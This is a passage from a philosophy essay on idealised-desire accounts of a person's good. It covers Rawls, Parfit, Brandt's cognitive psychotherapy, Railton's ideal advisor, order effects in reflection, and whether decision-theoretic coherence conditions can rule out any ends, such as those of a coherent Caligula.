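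Her more modest point is harder to answer. The original argument might have impressed a cynic, because it began with people pursuing their own interests. If the parties already care about justice above everything else, the cynic can reply that he doesn't. The designer has put the interest in justice into the procedure as an end, much as Sidgwick put in an equal concern for all existence, and it needs a separate defence.

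### What justice excludes

The principles that Rawls thinks the parties would choose guarantee equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and allow economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst off as much as possible. These principles limit which ends count. Rawls gives the example of someone who enjoys seeing other people with less liberty than himself. A utilitarian who counts every satisfaction has to give this pleasure some weight, even if other people's losses outweigh it. Rawls gives it none, because he holds that interests that require injustice have no value. He calls this the priority of right.

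The difference matters most when many people share a preference. Suppose 900 people in a town hate the mere thought that anyone practises the religion of the other 100. If each of the 900 would gain 1 unit from suppressing it and each of the 100 believers would lose 5, the total gain would be 900 and the total loss 500. A utilitarian may point to further bad effects of persecution, but these may not be large enough to outweigh the gain. Rawls leaves the 900 units out of the calculation, because the believers' equal liberty does not depend on how strongly other people feel.

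Under the thin theory, the man who wants to humiliate his colleagues may have a rational plan. The full theory excludes that plan from his good if it requires violating their rights. Such exclusions are fixed, because they are the same for everyone, but Rawls derives them from the agreement behind the veil of ignorance, not from the man's own idealised desires.

These bans cover only ends that require injustice, so they don't apply to the grass-counter, the chess player or the politician who neglects his daughter without wronging anyone. Rawls thinks it is good that people want different things, within the limits of justice, because nobody can develop every human talent and people enjoy what others do with theirs. People need to agree about justice to settle their claims on one another, but they don't have a similar need to agree about what makes a life good. Rawls treats opinions about someone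 else's good as advice that she is free to ignore.

### People for whom justice is not a good

Near the end of the book, Rawls asks whether being just is good for the person who is just. He asks whether the thin theory gives people in a just society who already have a sense of justice a reason to keep it. Appealing to their desire to be just would make the question trivial, so he looks for other reasons.

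Rawls gives several reasons why being just is good for a person. Someone who only pretends to be just has to keep up the deception, and loses spontaneity. She also can't easily choose whom she harms, since cheating on her taxes hurts her friends along with everybody else. The Aristotelian Principle implies that people enjoy taking a full part in a society that develops many more human abilities than any of them could develop alone, and taking a full part requires accepting the society's principles. Finally, Rawls thinks people want to express their nature as free and equal rational beings, and that they can do so only by giving justice priority over their other aims.

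All of these reasons depend on what a person is like. A man who has no close friends, lies without effort and has little interest in what other people achieve might not be moved by any of them. Rawls accepts this, and writes of such people that "their nature is their misfortune." He cites the philosopher Philippa Foot's argument that one cannot truthfully recommend justice to them as a virtue, and agrees with her, provided that recommending it means claiming that it would be rational for them as individuals.

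Rawls still thinks a just society may force such people to comply. The parties in the original position would not agree that people have to obey only when it benefits them, because that would be general egoism, which they reject. Each of them gains if everyone else is just, so it is rational for them to authorise penalties. This justifies punishing the man who lies without effort, but it does not show that he has any reason of his own to care about justice.

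### Whether Rawls's reasons depend on desires

Parfit used this passage as evidence that Rawls has a desire-based view of reasons. *Parfit, Rawls and Deliberative Rationality* (2012), a blog post that defends a Kantian reading of Rawls, reports the argument from Parfit's 2002 Tanner Lectures. According to Parfit, Rawls thinks that people rationally ought to do whatever would best achieve what they would most want after informed deliberation. On this view, someone who does not care about morality and would benefit from injustice has no reason to be just.

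The blog post replies that Rawls bases his theory on primary goods and on persons as free and equal rational beings, not on desires. It treats the ends expressed in primary goods as ones people should rationally accept for their own sake. It also claims that Rawls mentions Foot's view without endorsing it, and that deliberative rationality still makes demands on people who reject justice.

The text clearly favours Parfit on Foot, since Rawls writes that her view is "surely correct" as he interprets it. He also defines the good as "the satisfaction of rational desire". Primary goods do not support the Kantian reading either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Rawls never defends them as good in themselves, only as useful for many purposes. Even his most Kantian argument for being just depends on the desire to express one's nature as a free and equal rational being.

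Piper likewise describes the parties in the original position as instrumentally rational and motivated by desire. But that is weaker evidence for Parfit, because the parties are imaginary, and Rawls warns readers not to confuse their motives with those of real people.

The Kantian reading works much better as an account of what is right. The principles of justice apply to the man who lies without effort, regardless of what he wants, and his wish to cheat has no weight against them. Rawls also says only that some people may lack sufficient reason "as defined by the thin theory" to keep their sense of justice. That leaves room for another kind of reason that would come from the principles of right and apply to everyone. He does not say in this passage that such reasons exist, so a Kantian has to supply them.

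So Parfit is right about Rawls's theory of a person's good, and his critic is right that Rawls's theory of justice does not rest on whatever people happen to want. Idealised preferences have no fixed ends on either reading. A fully informed person may have no interest in justice on Parfit's reading, while on the Kantian reading justice binds her whether or not she would want it.

### Why the good can stay open

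This explains why Rawls is not troubled by the grass-counter. He argues that if what is right is whatever produces the most good, any vagueness about what is good also makes it vague what is right. Philosophers who hold such a theory therefore have a strong motive to find a single end, such as pleasure, by which to measure every life. Rawls doesn't need one, because his principles settle people's claims on each other before anyone has chosen between the church and the museum. He can therefore leave that choice to the traveller.

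Anyone who adopts Rawls's definition of the good without his principles of justice loses this protection. If what is right depends on adding up how far people get what they would ideally want, the man who wants to humiliate his colleagues has a claim that other people's claims must outweigh. His claim would disappear only if better information or clearer thinking removed the desire.

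## Correcting desires with facts and experience

Rawls assumes full information but says little about how facts are supposed to change a desire. How they do so determines whether they could stop a man from wanting to humiliate his colleagues. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton describe the process in more detail. Brandt exposes a person's desires to the facts and keeps the ones that survive. Railton imagines a fully informed version of the person and asks what that version would advise.

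### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, and her desires fade, persist or change in response. Loeb (1995) quotes Brandt's summary of the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Brandt wants this reflection to be free of value judgements. A therapist could describe to a man who humiliates his colleagues how they feel when he does it, but she could not tell him that humiliating people is bad.

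Suppose a woman has disliked the sea ever since a wave knocked her over when she was four. Whenever she notices the dislike, she reminds herself that the bay near her house is calm and that she now swims well. Brandt counts the dislike as irrational if it fades after a few months of this, but as rational if it would never fade, even though it began with an accident.

The repetition matters because people often know a fact without feeling its force. Adrian Piper gives an example in *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. A twenty-year-old knows that at sixty he will be very afraid of dying from lung cancer, but sixty is too far away to worry him now. Sidgwick's champagne drinker has the same problem over a shorter time. Brandt's therapy might remove the young man's desire to start smoking without teaching him anything new.

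Brandt saw that his test could rule out too many likings. People learn most of their likings by association, often in childhood. A man may love Christmas carols because he first heard them while waiting for presents, and Brandt worried that even love of one's mother might have this kind of origin. If the therapy dissolved all such associations, almost every learned liking would count as irrational. Brandt replied that a liking is irrational only to the extent that repeating the facts to oneself would diminish it. The man's love of carols is therefore not irrational if it survives repeated reminders of how he acquired it.

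Piper objects that Brandt has drawn no real distinction, because what "would actually" happen is still only what happens in an imagined situation. This objection seems hasty. We can imagine a wine glass bouncing off a stone floor, but if someone dropped it, it would break. Similarly, there is a difference between what we can imagine happening to the man's love of carols and what would happen to it, given his psychology.

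Her better objection is that Brandt confuses conditioning with deliberation. His test may identify psychologically healthy desires, but that doesn't make them rational. A prejudice learned early might survive any number of reminders while a mild fondness for carols might not survive a dozen, perhaps only because the prejudice is more deeply rooted.

Piper compares two readings of Brandt's test with two readings of John Stuart Mill's claim that experienced judges can identify the higher pleasures. On the first reading, any desire that survives the therapy is rational because it survives, whatever the explanation. On the second, some desires survive because they were already rational, and the therapy reveals this. Only the first reading fits Brandt's aim of keeping value judgements out, but it gives him no ground for criticising the man who humiliates his colleagues if the man still wants to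 do so after considering all the facts.

### Railton's advisor

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. He calls the result A+. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's position. The answer is, roughly, what is good for A.

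His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, while plenty of clear fluids would soon help him and even ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids, but would still want him to drink them.

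Railton compares Lonnie with Tad, another traveller in the same condition, who wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Railton says this is because Tad's wants better reflected his interests. Those interests don't depend on anyone's opinion. Even if Lonnie convinced himself that milk was good for him, he would still feel ill after drinking it.

What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself can differ from what he wants for Lonnie, because becoming fully informed changes what a person has a use for. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows the time and so has no desire to look it up. Railton makes the same point about knowledge in general. A+ doesn't want more information, because he already has it all, but he may still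 want A to seek some.

The underlying mistake, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy, is to explain a fact about someone by what would be true of her under other conditions, when those conditions would themselves change the fact. The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's request for advice as an attempt to avoid this problem.

In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) gives another reason to ask for advice. A labourer's fully informed self has learned mathematics and knows the joy of proving difficult theorems. That self may long to work on one, but this longing has little bearing on what would make the labourer's life go well.

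Asking for advice doesn't remove every difference between the two selves. Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside his own desires when he imagines being A. He compares this to measuring instruments that disturb what they measure, and says we need a theory of the disturbance. Shemmer thinks the advisor is also limited by what he could reliably convey. If Lonnie has every reason to believe that milk will help, it may be irrational for him simply to start wanting water. Lonnie-Plus would have to want him to acquire the desire in some reasonable way, perhaps by hearing about dehydration from a doctor. If nobody could convey the relevant facts to Lonnie, it is less clear that Lonnie-Plus could reasonably want him to have the desire.

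### How a fact can change a final end

Lonnie already wanted to feel better, and he learns how from the advice. It is less obvious how facts could change something a person wants for its own sake.

Facts can correct a desire by showing a person that its object is not what she took it to be. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines Alfred, who wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is actually a simple robot without consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would no longer care about Doggo in the same way. He would presumably still want real puppies to be happy, so the correction removes a particular final end but leaves the more general concern behind it.

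Experience can also give a person a new desire. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supposes that he has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tasted it. He need not have any false beliefs about pineapple. Tasting it would tell him what it is like, but he would come to want it only because he is the sort of person who enjoys that taste. Someone else could taste it, learn just as much and never want more, without either of them making a mistake.

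The desire for pineapple is not in D, his starting desires, so D alone can't explain why it appears in the result. The result also depends on P, his dispositions to respond to facts and experiences, so we can write it as I(D, P). The new desire comes from P. It isn't fixed content, because fixed content would have to appear whatever D and P were, and a creature that tasted nothing would not acquire a taste for pineapple.

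Railton accepts this. He says that when someone's desires adjust to what she learns, reason or logic may not require the change, and it may be "merely psychological". He does not assume that everyone has the same intrinsic interests, meaning things that are good for a person without reference to any of her other interests. But he expects people's interests to be alike to the extent that they and their circumstances are alike, and these common interests are shared content.

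Railton allows that some people might be "put together" so that they need unappetising things to flourish. We can criticise a cruel desire as immoral and a philistine one on aesthetic grounds, but Railton warns against assuming that satisfying such desires could never be good for anyone. If a man humiliates his colleagues, a vivid description of their distress might make him sympathise and want to stop. But if he enjoys their distress, a more vivid description might only increase his pleasure.

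An objectivist could reply that friendship differs from pineapple because someone who experiences it fully and remains indifferent has failed to notice its worth. But Brandt and Railton do not include its worth among the facts they give the idealised person. On their accounts, a person could know everything about what friendship is like, including how much other people value it, and still not want it.

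### Brandt's benevolent choosers

When Brandt turns from desires to morality, he wants to show that rational people would choose a society whose moral code is designed to maximise happiness. But if therapy can leave someone without any concern for other people's happiness, it is not clear why that person would choose such a society.

According to Piper, Brandt considers only choosers whose desires would survive the therapy, and then only the benevolent ones among them. She says that this makes their choice of his preferred code "a foregone conclusion". In her view, their benevolence explains most of that choice and the therapy explains very little. Someone who cares about everybody's happiness has a reason to favour the code before any therapy, while someone who cares only about himself may have none even after it.

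Piper also considers whether a purely self-interested person might choose the same society. Suppose a man owns 80 of the 100 acres in a valley, and the land would produce more happiness if he owned only 50. He may gladly support a code on which people respect each other's property, because it protects his 80 acres. But Piper points out that the appeal of a society based on reciprocity does not carry over to one that maximises happiness, when some people can gain only if others lose. It also would not help Brandt if the landowner brought about the happier society by accident, because his choice would not have gone through the therapy that is supposed to make it rational.

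Piper's charge seems right about the moral code, which follows from a concern for others that Brandt requires of the choosers. Her charge is weaker against the therapy as an account of what is good for one person, because that account doesn't require anyone to be benevolent. Brandt could also argue that most people have some benevolence, which the therapy would leave in place. That is plausible, but benevolence would then be a common human trait, not something everyone would acquire from facts and logic.

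### Which facts, and how vividly

The designer of a procedure has to decide which facts to include, even if the procedure requires no particular motives. Murphy (1999) notes that Brandt includes only established facts, while Sidgwick and Railton ask for perfect or full information. Loeb objects that on Brandt's view, a person's good would depend implausibly on the science of her day. A desire to smoke could have passed Brandt's test before anyone knew that smoking causes lung cancer, while the same desire in a person with the same body could fail it a century later.

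Railton's version avoids this, but full information creates other difficulties. Carlsmith thinks a fully informed being would be more like a god than a well-read human. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, "galaxy Joe", who shows him an ideal world full of light bouncing off tiny mirrored machines. Galaxy Joe says that it is a bit like happiness but cannot explain its appeal to an ordinary human. Given a choice between creating this world and creating one of happy puppies playing in the grass, Carlsmith doesn't know whether to trust galaxy Joe or treat him as an alien. Learning that he would agree with galaxy Joe if he became him doesn't help much.

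A designer could instead restrict the procedure to relevant facts, but she would then need a test of relevance. If she chose the facts that lead people towards worthwhile ends, she would first have to judge which ends are worthwhile. A more neutral test would count a fact as relevant if thinking about it would change what the person wants. But thinking about a fact can change desires in ways that don't look like improvements, especially when someone imagines it very vividly. The philosopher Allan Gibbard raises this objection, using cases in which vividness distorts a person's desires.

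Suppose a woman has decided to give her brother a kidney, knowing the risks and what the surgeons will do. If she watched a film of the operation every evening for a month, she might lose her nerve. Everything in the film would be true and relevant to her choice, yet most people would not conclude that her wish to help her brother had been irrational.

One could reply that she has not imagined enough, and that she should picture her brother's recovery as vividly as the operation. In a similar example from Carlsmith, a man called Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that the money could save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. If he imagined those lives vividly, he would give the money away. For a fair comparison, he should presumably also imagine years of playing the piano. But it is hard to say what would make the two equally vivid. Denny might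 imagine one child's recovery in as much detail as one evening of music, or he might spend as long imagining each. These methods could lead him to different decisions, and neither follows from the requirement that he know the facts.

David Velleman (1988) argues that the same fact can move people differently when they represent it differently. Brandt's therapy requires the patient to consider all the available relevant information, but she can consider a piece of information in many ways. The woman might tell herself that 97 in every 100 donors avoid serious complications, or that 3 in every 100 suffer them. She might look at a chart, or spend an afternoon with one of the three. If the chart makes her want to go ahead and the afternoon makes her want to withdraw, the designer has to decide which response counts. Accuracy can't decide it, because both representations are accurate. Having the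 woman do both doesn't settle it either, because the result will depend on how much time she gives to each.

Sobel thinks the purpose of giving people information is to let them grasp accurately what an option would be like. That is a good reason to prefer tasting pineapple to reading about its sugar content. His view also helps with the donor's questions about pain and recovery, but less with her reason for donating, which is that her brother should live. She cares about what living would be like for him, and nothing she could feel in advance would be that experience.

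### Comparing very different lives

The same problem becomes much larger when someone chooses a whole way of life. Rosati (1995) calls theories like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" theories. She says they appeal because they offer a standard for ranking lives that are otherwise hard to compare, even if we could never apply it ourselves. To rank the lives fairly, the advisor has to appreciate every one of them. Rosati and Sobel both argue that no single viewpoint allows this.

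A woman who might become a nun or a touring musician may be unable to know both lives from the inside. What convent life is like depends partly on having faith and not missing what one has given up. A musician who visits a convent for a week doesn't learn what it is like to live there in that state. If she stays for thirty years and acquires the faith, she may no longer be able to enjoy life on tour as she once would have.

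Sobel makes this objection in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), where he concludes that the approach is unworkable. crazy88 and a co-author set out his argument in the LessWrong post. Its premises are that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can stop her from experiencing another without bias. Sobel thinks the best remedy would be amnesia. The advisor would live as a nun, forget it, live as a musician, forget that too, and then remember both lives at once.

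He finds two faults with this remedy. Suddenly remembering the convent alongside thousands of other lives may be nothing like living there while believing it was her only life, so she may misjudge it in the way the amnesia was supposed to prevent. The process might also drive her mad. We could require her to stay sane, but perhaps nobody similar enough to the original woman would stay sane through it.

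Sobel has two other objections. A person's outlook changes over time, so there may be a different advisor for each moment of her life, and these advisors may disagree. An advisor who has known perfection might also see her ordinary self as we might see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that she would be better off dead. The advisor might think this because ordinary life falls so far short of perfection, even if the person's actual life is good.

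One reply is to use many advisors. The LessWrong post suggests simulating versions of a person who have developed along different paths and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. Nobody has to live as both a nun and a musician, so the amnesia is unnecessary. The authors concede that no member could compare her own life with all the others. If most paths led to madness, a parliament chosen at random might also have a mad majority. They think the method could still help someone discover what she values, even if it can't define what is good for her. But its designer has to decide who gets a seat and how the votes count. If eight members out of ten have lived on tour and two in convents, the result may just reflect how the designer chose them.

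Railton can reply differently because he holds that Lonnie's need for fluids consists in facts about Lonnie and his surroundings, which the imaginary advisor only helps to identify. If the advisor goes mad, he becomes an unreliable guide, but Lonnie still needs water. This reply is convincing for dehydration because we can learn what Lonnie needs by other means. It is harder to apply to the nun and the musician. For Railton, the relevant facts about a person are those that would lead her fully informed self to an answer. If that self can't fairly compare the two lives, we need another way to tell which facts favour one life over the other.

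Murphy and Railton also suggest more modest claims. Murphy thinks that theories that require less than full information might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Railton allows that several lives may be equally good for a person, which he says makes her good plural but not problematic. This seems reasonable for the convent and the tour, but it would be less satisfying if the advisor's answer changed whenever she considered them in a different order.

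### The order of reflection

Suppose a man is deciding whether to leave his job and teach in another country. He will hear one argument in favour, with a strength of +3 for him, and one against, with a strength of −2. If he weighed them evenly, the total would be +1 and he would go. But suppose he gives double weight to whichever argument he hears first. If he hears the favourable argument first, the total is 2 × 3 − 2 = +4, and he goes. If he hears the other first, the total is 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, and he stays. He hears the same two arguments in both cases and makes no factual mistake.

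Brandt's insistence on repetition might help. If the advantage of being first shrank as the man went over the arguments again, the two totals would get closer.

| Weight of the argument heard first | Favourable argument first | Unfavourable argument first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4 | −1 |
| 1.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| 1.25 | +1.75 | +0.5 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 |

By the time the weight had fallen to 1.25, he would go in either case. Whether real order effects fade like this is an empirical question, and they might instead get stronger. Someone who first hears about the children he could teach may start to notice such children more often, while someone who first hears about his ageing parents may start to visit them more. Each repetition could then reinforce the difference.

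Railton is aware of the difficulty. He suggests that we could work out what A+ would want by adding beliefs to A a few at a time, since we often know how a small change in belief would alter someone's desires. But he says this works only if the order of the changes does not affect the final result, and he calls this "a big 'if'". He also observes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires. If that held generally, a complete set of beliefs might determine someone's desires regardless of how he acquired the beliefs. The observation is weak support, though, because people who share beliefs have often grown up in similar places, which could explain their similar desires.

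In experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, professional philosophers' judgements about imaginary moral cases depended partly on the order in which they read the cases. The experiments measured the moral judgements of imperfectly informed people, not what anyone would want for its own sake after full reflection, so they can't show that ideal desires would depend on order. But they do make it risky to assume that training in careful argument removes the effect.

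Sobel describes how a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream would deal with order. The taster cleans her palate between flavours, and the experimenters vary the sequence so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first. They don't need to know which flavour ought to win, because they can find out how each one tastes without the toothpaste. The man who is thinking of leaving his job may not have any comparable reaction to each argument on its own. We can call the doubled weight a distortion only because the example stipulated strengths of +3 and −2. If we knew only what he wants after each sequence, neither desire would obviously be the distorted one.

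### Choosing between the answers

A designer who finds that order matters can either choose one sequence or accept more than one answer. If she chooses one, she needs to explain why it is better. She might say that it puts duties to parents before adventure, or that it gives fresh ideas a better hearing, but both reasons rely on values that the facts did not supply. If everyone first had to hear the case for helping strangers, and this made them all more generous, their generosity would come partly from the designer.

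She might try to avoid this by averaging. In the first row of the table, the average of +4 and −1 is +1.5, so the man should go. But averaging treats the two sequences as equally good, which is also a choice. With many arguments there are also far too many sequences for any real person to hear, since even six arguments can come in 720 orders.

Another idea is to let the man choose the sequence, since the result is meant to be his. Carlsmith finds several problems with this. The man may have conflicting views about how to reflect, as he does about whether to go. If his present preferences about reflection settle the matter, he can never be mistaken about them, even though other people seem to make mistakes of this kind. For example, a man who wanted to fix all his opinions at twenty would make ignorance part of his ideal. It is also unclear why a preference about how to reflect should have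 authority over all his other preferences.

Asking how he would choose to reflect if he were already idealised would not help, because he would need to know which idealisation to use, and that is what he is trying to decide. Some procedures would lead him to endorse those same procedures, but Carlsmith points out that this test is too easy to pass, because brainwashing could leave a person convinced that it had shown him the truth. Adding a further check on each step does not help either, since the check might also be mistaken and need checking.

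He gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that if he read it, he would become an egoist and would then think the book had shown him a better way to live. If his idealisation includes reading the book, his ideal self is an egoist, but leaving it out would exclude something that full information seems to include. He already knows what the book would do to him, so predicting its effect more accurately will not settle whether his idealisation should include it.

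These problems would matter much less if every reasonable procedure gave the same result. Carlsmith thinks this is possible. He also thinks some results would be common even if his possible ideal selves didn't fully agree. For example, very few of them would devote themselves to eating bricks. When they disagree, he can still learn from them and decide for himself how much authority each one has. But he concludes that people can't always aim to become whatever their ideal selves would be, and that they sometimes have to create themselves by choosing.

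The altruist's choice need not be arbitrary, because he can refuse to read the novel out of concern for the people he now helps. That is a good reason from his present point of view, but it rests on a desire he had before the idealisation began, and an egoist who had read the book would not share it. David Enoch also asks why ideal desires should have any more authority than actual ones if there is no independent truth for them to track. The altruist can decide about the book without answering that question, but he has to admit that he is protecting an end he already has and has not found out what his ideal self wants.

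## Making desires coherent, and whether that rules out any end

Someone who knows all the facts and has imagined them vividly may still have circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Many idealisations therefore also require a person's preferences to be coherent. Decision theorists, who study rational choice mathematically, have defined coherence so precisely that we can prove whether it gives people any ends or takes any away.

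### The usual conditions

In the usual notation, x ≽ y means that a person prefers x to y or is indifferent between them, and x ≻ y means that she strictly prefers x. Yasgur (2011), in *Reasons, Rationality and Preferences*, notes that decision theory, game theory and much of economics assume that rational preferences are complete and transitive. Theories of choice under risk usually add independence, a condition on preferences between lotteries, which give outcomes with known probabilities.

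| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can rank any two options | x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both |
| Transitivity | If x is at least as high as y in her ranking, and y as high as z, then x is at least as high as z | If x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of z to both options does not change how she ranks them | x ≽ y if and only if px + (1 − p)z ≽ py + (1 − p)z, for any p above 0 and up to 1 |

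A coin toss illustrates independence. If she prefers tea to coffee, she should prefer a toss that gives her tea on heads and water on tails to one that gives her coffee on heads and water on tails. The tosses differ only in what she gets on heads, and there she would rather have tea.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose the woman with the circular preferences has a cup of tea and will pay 10 pence to exchange any drink for one she prefers. She pays to exchange the tea for water, pays again to exchange the water for coffee, and pays a third time to get her tea back. She now has the drink she started with and 30 pence less. The argument assumes only that she would rather keep her money, not that money is worth having.

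Completeness is harder to defend. Yasgur discusses an argument by the economist Michael Mandler that no single idea of preference supports both conditions. If a preference is just a choice, we can easily secure completeness by threatening someone with something much worse unless she picks x or y. But her pick need not mean she thinks she will be better off with it, and the money pump requires preferences to be such judgements. A woman who can't compare the convent with life as a touring musician might choose the tour under threat without ranking it higher. If Mandler is right, coherence may require less than decision theorists usually assume. That would not help anyone who hopes to derive ends from coherence, since removing a condition can only allow more rankings.

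John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent a person's preferences if they meet all three conditions and a technical one called continuity. The function gives each outcome a number, and the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, if someone prefers tea to water, we can set tea at 10 and water at 0. If she is indifferent between coffee for certain and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of water, coffee must be 7. We could equally have set tea at 50 and water at 30, which would put coffee at 44. The numbers only summarise her preferences and do not measure how much pleasure the drinks give her or how good they are.

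### Swapping two outcomes

None of these conditions mentions any particular outcome, so if a ranking satisfies them, it will still satisfy them after we swap any two outcomes throughout the ranking. This suggests that the conditions can't require anyone to have a particular final end.

Suppose Carol gives pleasure a utility of 10, dreamless sleep 4 and agony 0. Dan has the same ranking with pleasure and agony swapped.

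| | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 10 | 0 |
| Dreamless sleep | 4 | 4 |
| Agony | 0 | 10 |
| 70% pleasure, 30% agony | 7 | 3 |
| 30% pleasure, 70% agony | 3 | 7 |

Carol would rather take the lottery that probably gives pleasure than sleep, and would rather sleep than take the lottery that probably gives agony. Dan's preferences are the other way round, but both of them maximise expected utility and satisfy independence. A coin toss between sleep and the lottery that probably gives pleasure has an expected utility of 5.5 for Carol, who still prefers it to sleep, and 3.5 for Dan, who still prefers sleep.

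For the general proof, let s(L) be any lottery L with pleasure and agony swapped. Dan prefers L to M exactly when Carol prefers s(L) to s(M). If Dan ranked L above M and M above N, but not L above N, then Carol would rank s(L) above s(M) and s(M) above s(N), but not s(L) above s(N). Her preferences would then be intransitive, contrary to our assumption. Completeness carries over in the same way. So does independence, because swapping the outcomes before mixing two lotteries gives the same result as swapping them afterwards.

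So the conditions can't require everyone to prefer pleasure to agony, because Dan satisfies them. They don't even require a person to want anything, since someone indifferent between all outcomes also satisfies them. Decision theorists have long accepted this. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, quotes David Gauthier's remark that the theory of rational choice "disclaims all concern with the ends of action", and Michael Resnik's that under the theory there is no distinction between the goals of a sadist and those of a missionary.

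Someone with incoherent preferences also needs a way to repair them. The woman with the circular preferences can break the cycle by reversing any one of the three, and which one she reverses determines whether tea, coffee or water ranks first. The conditions don't determine which one she should reverse. If she gives up the weakest, the result depends on her starting desires. If the designer of the procedure requires her to resolve every conflict in favour of the healthiest drink, the designer has given her an end.

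### What the swapping argument does not cover

Some conditions mention particular things, as Rawls's ban on pure time preference mentions times, and a swap can break these. Suppose a man gives a good day a utility of 10 and a bad day 0, whether it comes this year or next. If we swap the utilities of only next year's good and bad days, he will want good days this year and bad days next year. He is still coherent, but he now cares, for no further reason, about when things happen, much like Parfit's imagined man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Rawls's ban would rule out this preference, but not a preference for bad days in both years.

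The same is true of conditions that mention persons. A rule that nobody may count for more than anybody else excludes selfishness, but someone who wants everyone to suffer equally can obey it. Other conditions do favour certain kinds of outcome, such as the common assumption in economics that people prefer more goods to fewer. But a hermit who wants to own as little as possible would violate that assumption without being incoherent.

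The argument also doesn't cover procedures that work through human psychology. A woman trying to make her preferences consistent might notice how much she minds her own pain and begin to mind other people's more. Human beings don't react to agony as they do to pleasure, so we can't assume that somebody with the opposite preferences would change in the opposite way. But if nearly everyone became kinder in this way, kindness would only be content that their idealised preferences happened to share.

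Someone like Dan may not be possible. Being in agony seems to involve wanting it to stop, so if he welcomed the whole experience, it might no longer be agony. But this would be a fact about agony, not a consequence of the coherence conditions. The problem is also much smaller if Dan wants other people to be in agony.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagines someone like this, a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who aims to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs and makes no logical errors. He knows exactly how his victims feel, and the knowledge adds to his enjoyment.

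The swapping argument explains why we can't fault a cruel emperor's ends as incoherent. A kind emperor might rank outcomes by how little his subjects suffer. If we swap the best outcome with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on, we get a ranking by how much they suffer, which is just as coherent.

The philosopher Sharon Street defends Humean constructivism, the view that a person's reasons depend on what follows from her own judgements about what she has reason to do, together with the ordinary facts. On this view, those judgements have no further facts about reasons to match, but a person can still be wrong about her reasons. If Maria judges that she has conclusive reason to be in Rome by Friday, and flying is the only way to get there, she has a reason to fly even if she has not thought of it. But if Caligula's judgements are coherent and all favour cruelty, on Street's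 view he has reason to be cruel.

Street accepts this conclusion, which is less alarming than it sounds. Real people who enjoy cruelty usually value other things too, such as their friends or their reputations, and these may give them reason to stop. To have no such reason, Caligula must value nothing else that could give him one, or always value it less than cruelty, which makes him very unlike a human being. Everyone else still has reason to stop him, given what they value. Street's view implies only that they can't truthfully tell him he has a reason of his own to stop.

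Objectivists reject constructivism because they think his victims' agony is a reason not to torture them, whatever he wants. They make a similar objection about omissions. If a man could save a drowning child without giving anything up, but nothing he values gives him a reason to, Street has to conclude that he has no reason to save the child.

Kantians such as Korsgaard deny that Caligula is coherent, because they hold that every agent accepts moral principles. This claim about what agency involves goes far beyond the three conditions on preferences.

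Some philosophers argue instead that Caligula can't fully understand what he is doing. To understand someone's suffering completely, he would have to represent how it feels from the inside, and they think nobody can do this without being against the suffering, just as nobody can welcome the whole of his own agony. This is a serious challenge to Gibbard's description, but Caligula might be horrified when he imagines having the feeling himself and still be glad that his victim has it. For the argument to work, his horror must extend to the victim's having it. Even if it does, the argument shows only that he couldn't be cruel with a full understanding of the facts. He could stay ignorant and be cruel while remaining perfectly coherent.

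One can accept that Caligula is coherent without accepting that he has reason to torture people. The swapping argument proves only that he can be coherent. Street's conclusion about his reasons also depends on her view that there is nothing for his judgements to get wrong.

### Maurice's holiday

A moderate Humean thinks that rationality requires only that preferences be consistent, and that people may otherwise want anything. An extreme Humean thinks that any pattern of preferences is rational. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) argues that nobody can hold the moderate position, because consistency rules out nothing unless some preferences are irrational in themselves.

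Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, introduces the problem with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers her guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one he leaves. He takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when she offers him the two apples, he politely takes the small one. His choices seem circular, but they make sense once we distinguish taking the big apple and leaving his host an orange from taking the big apple and leaving her the small one.

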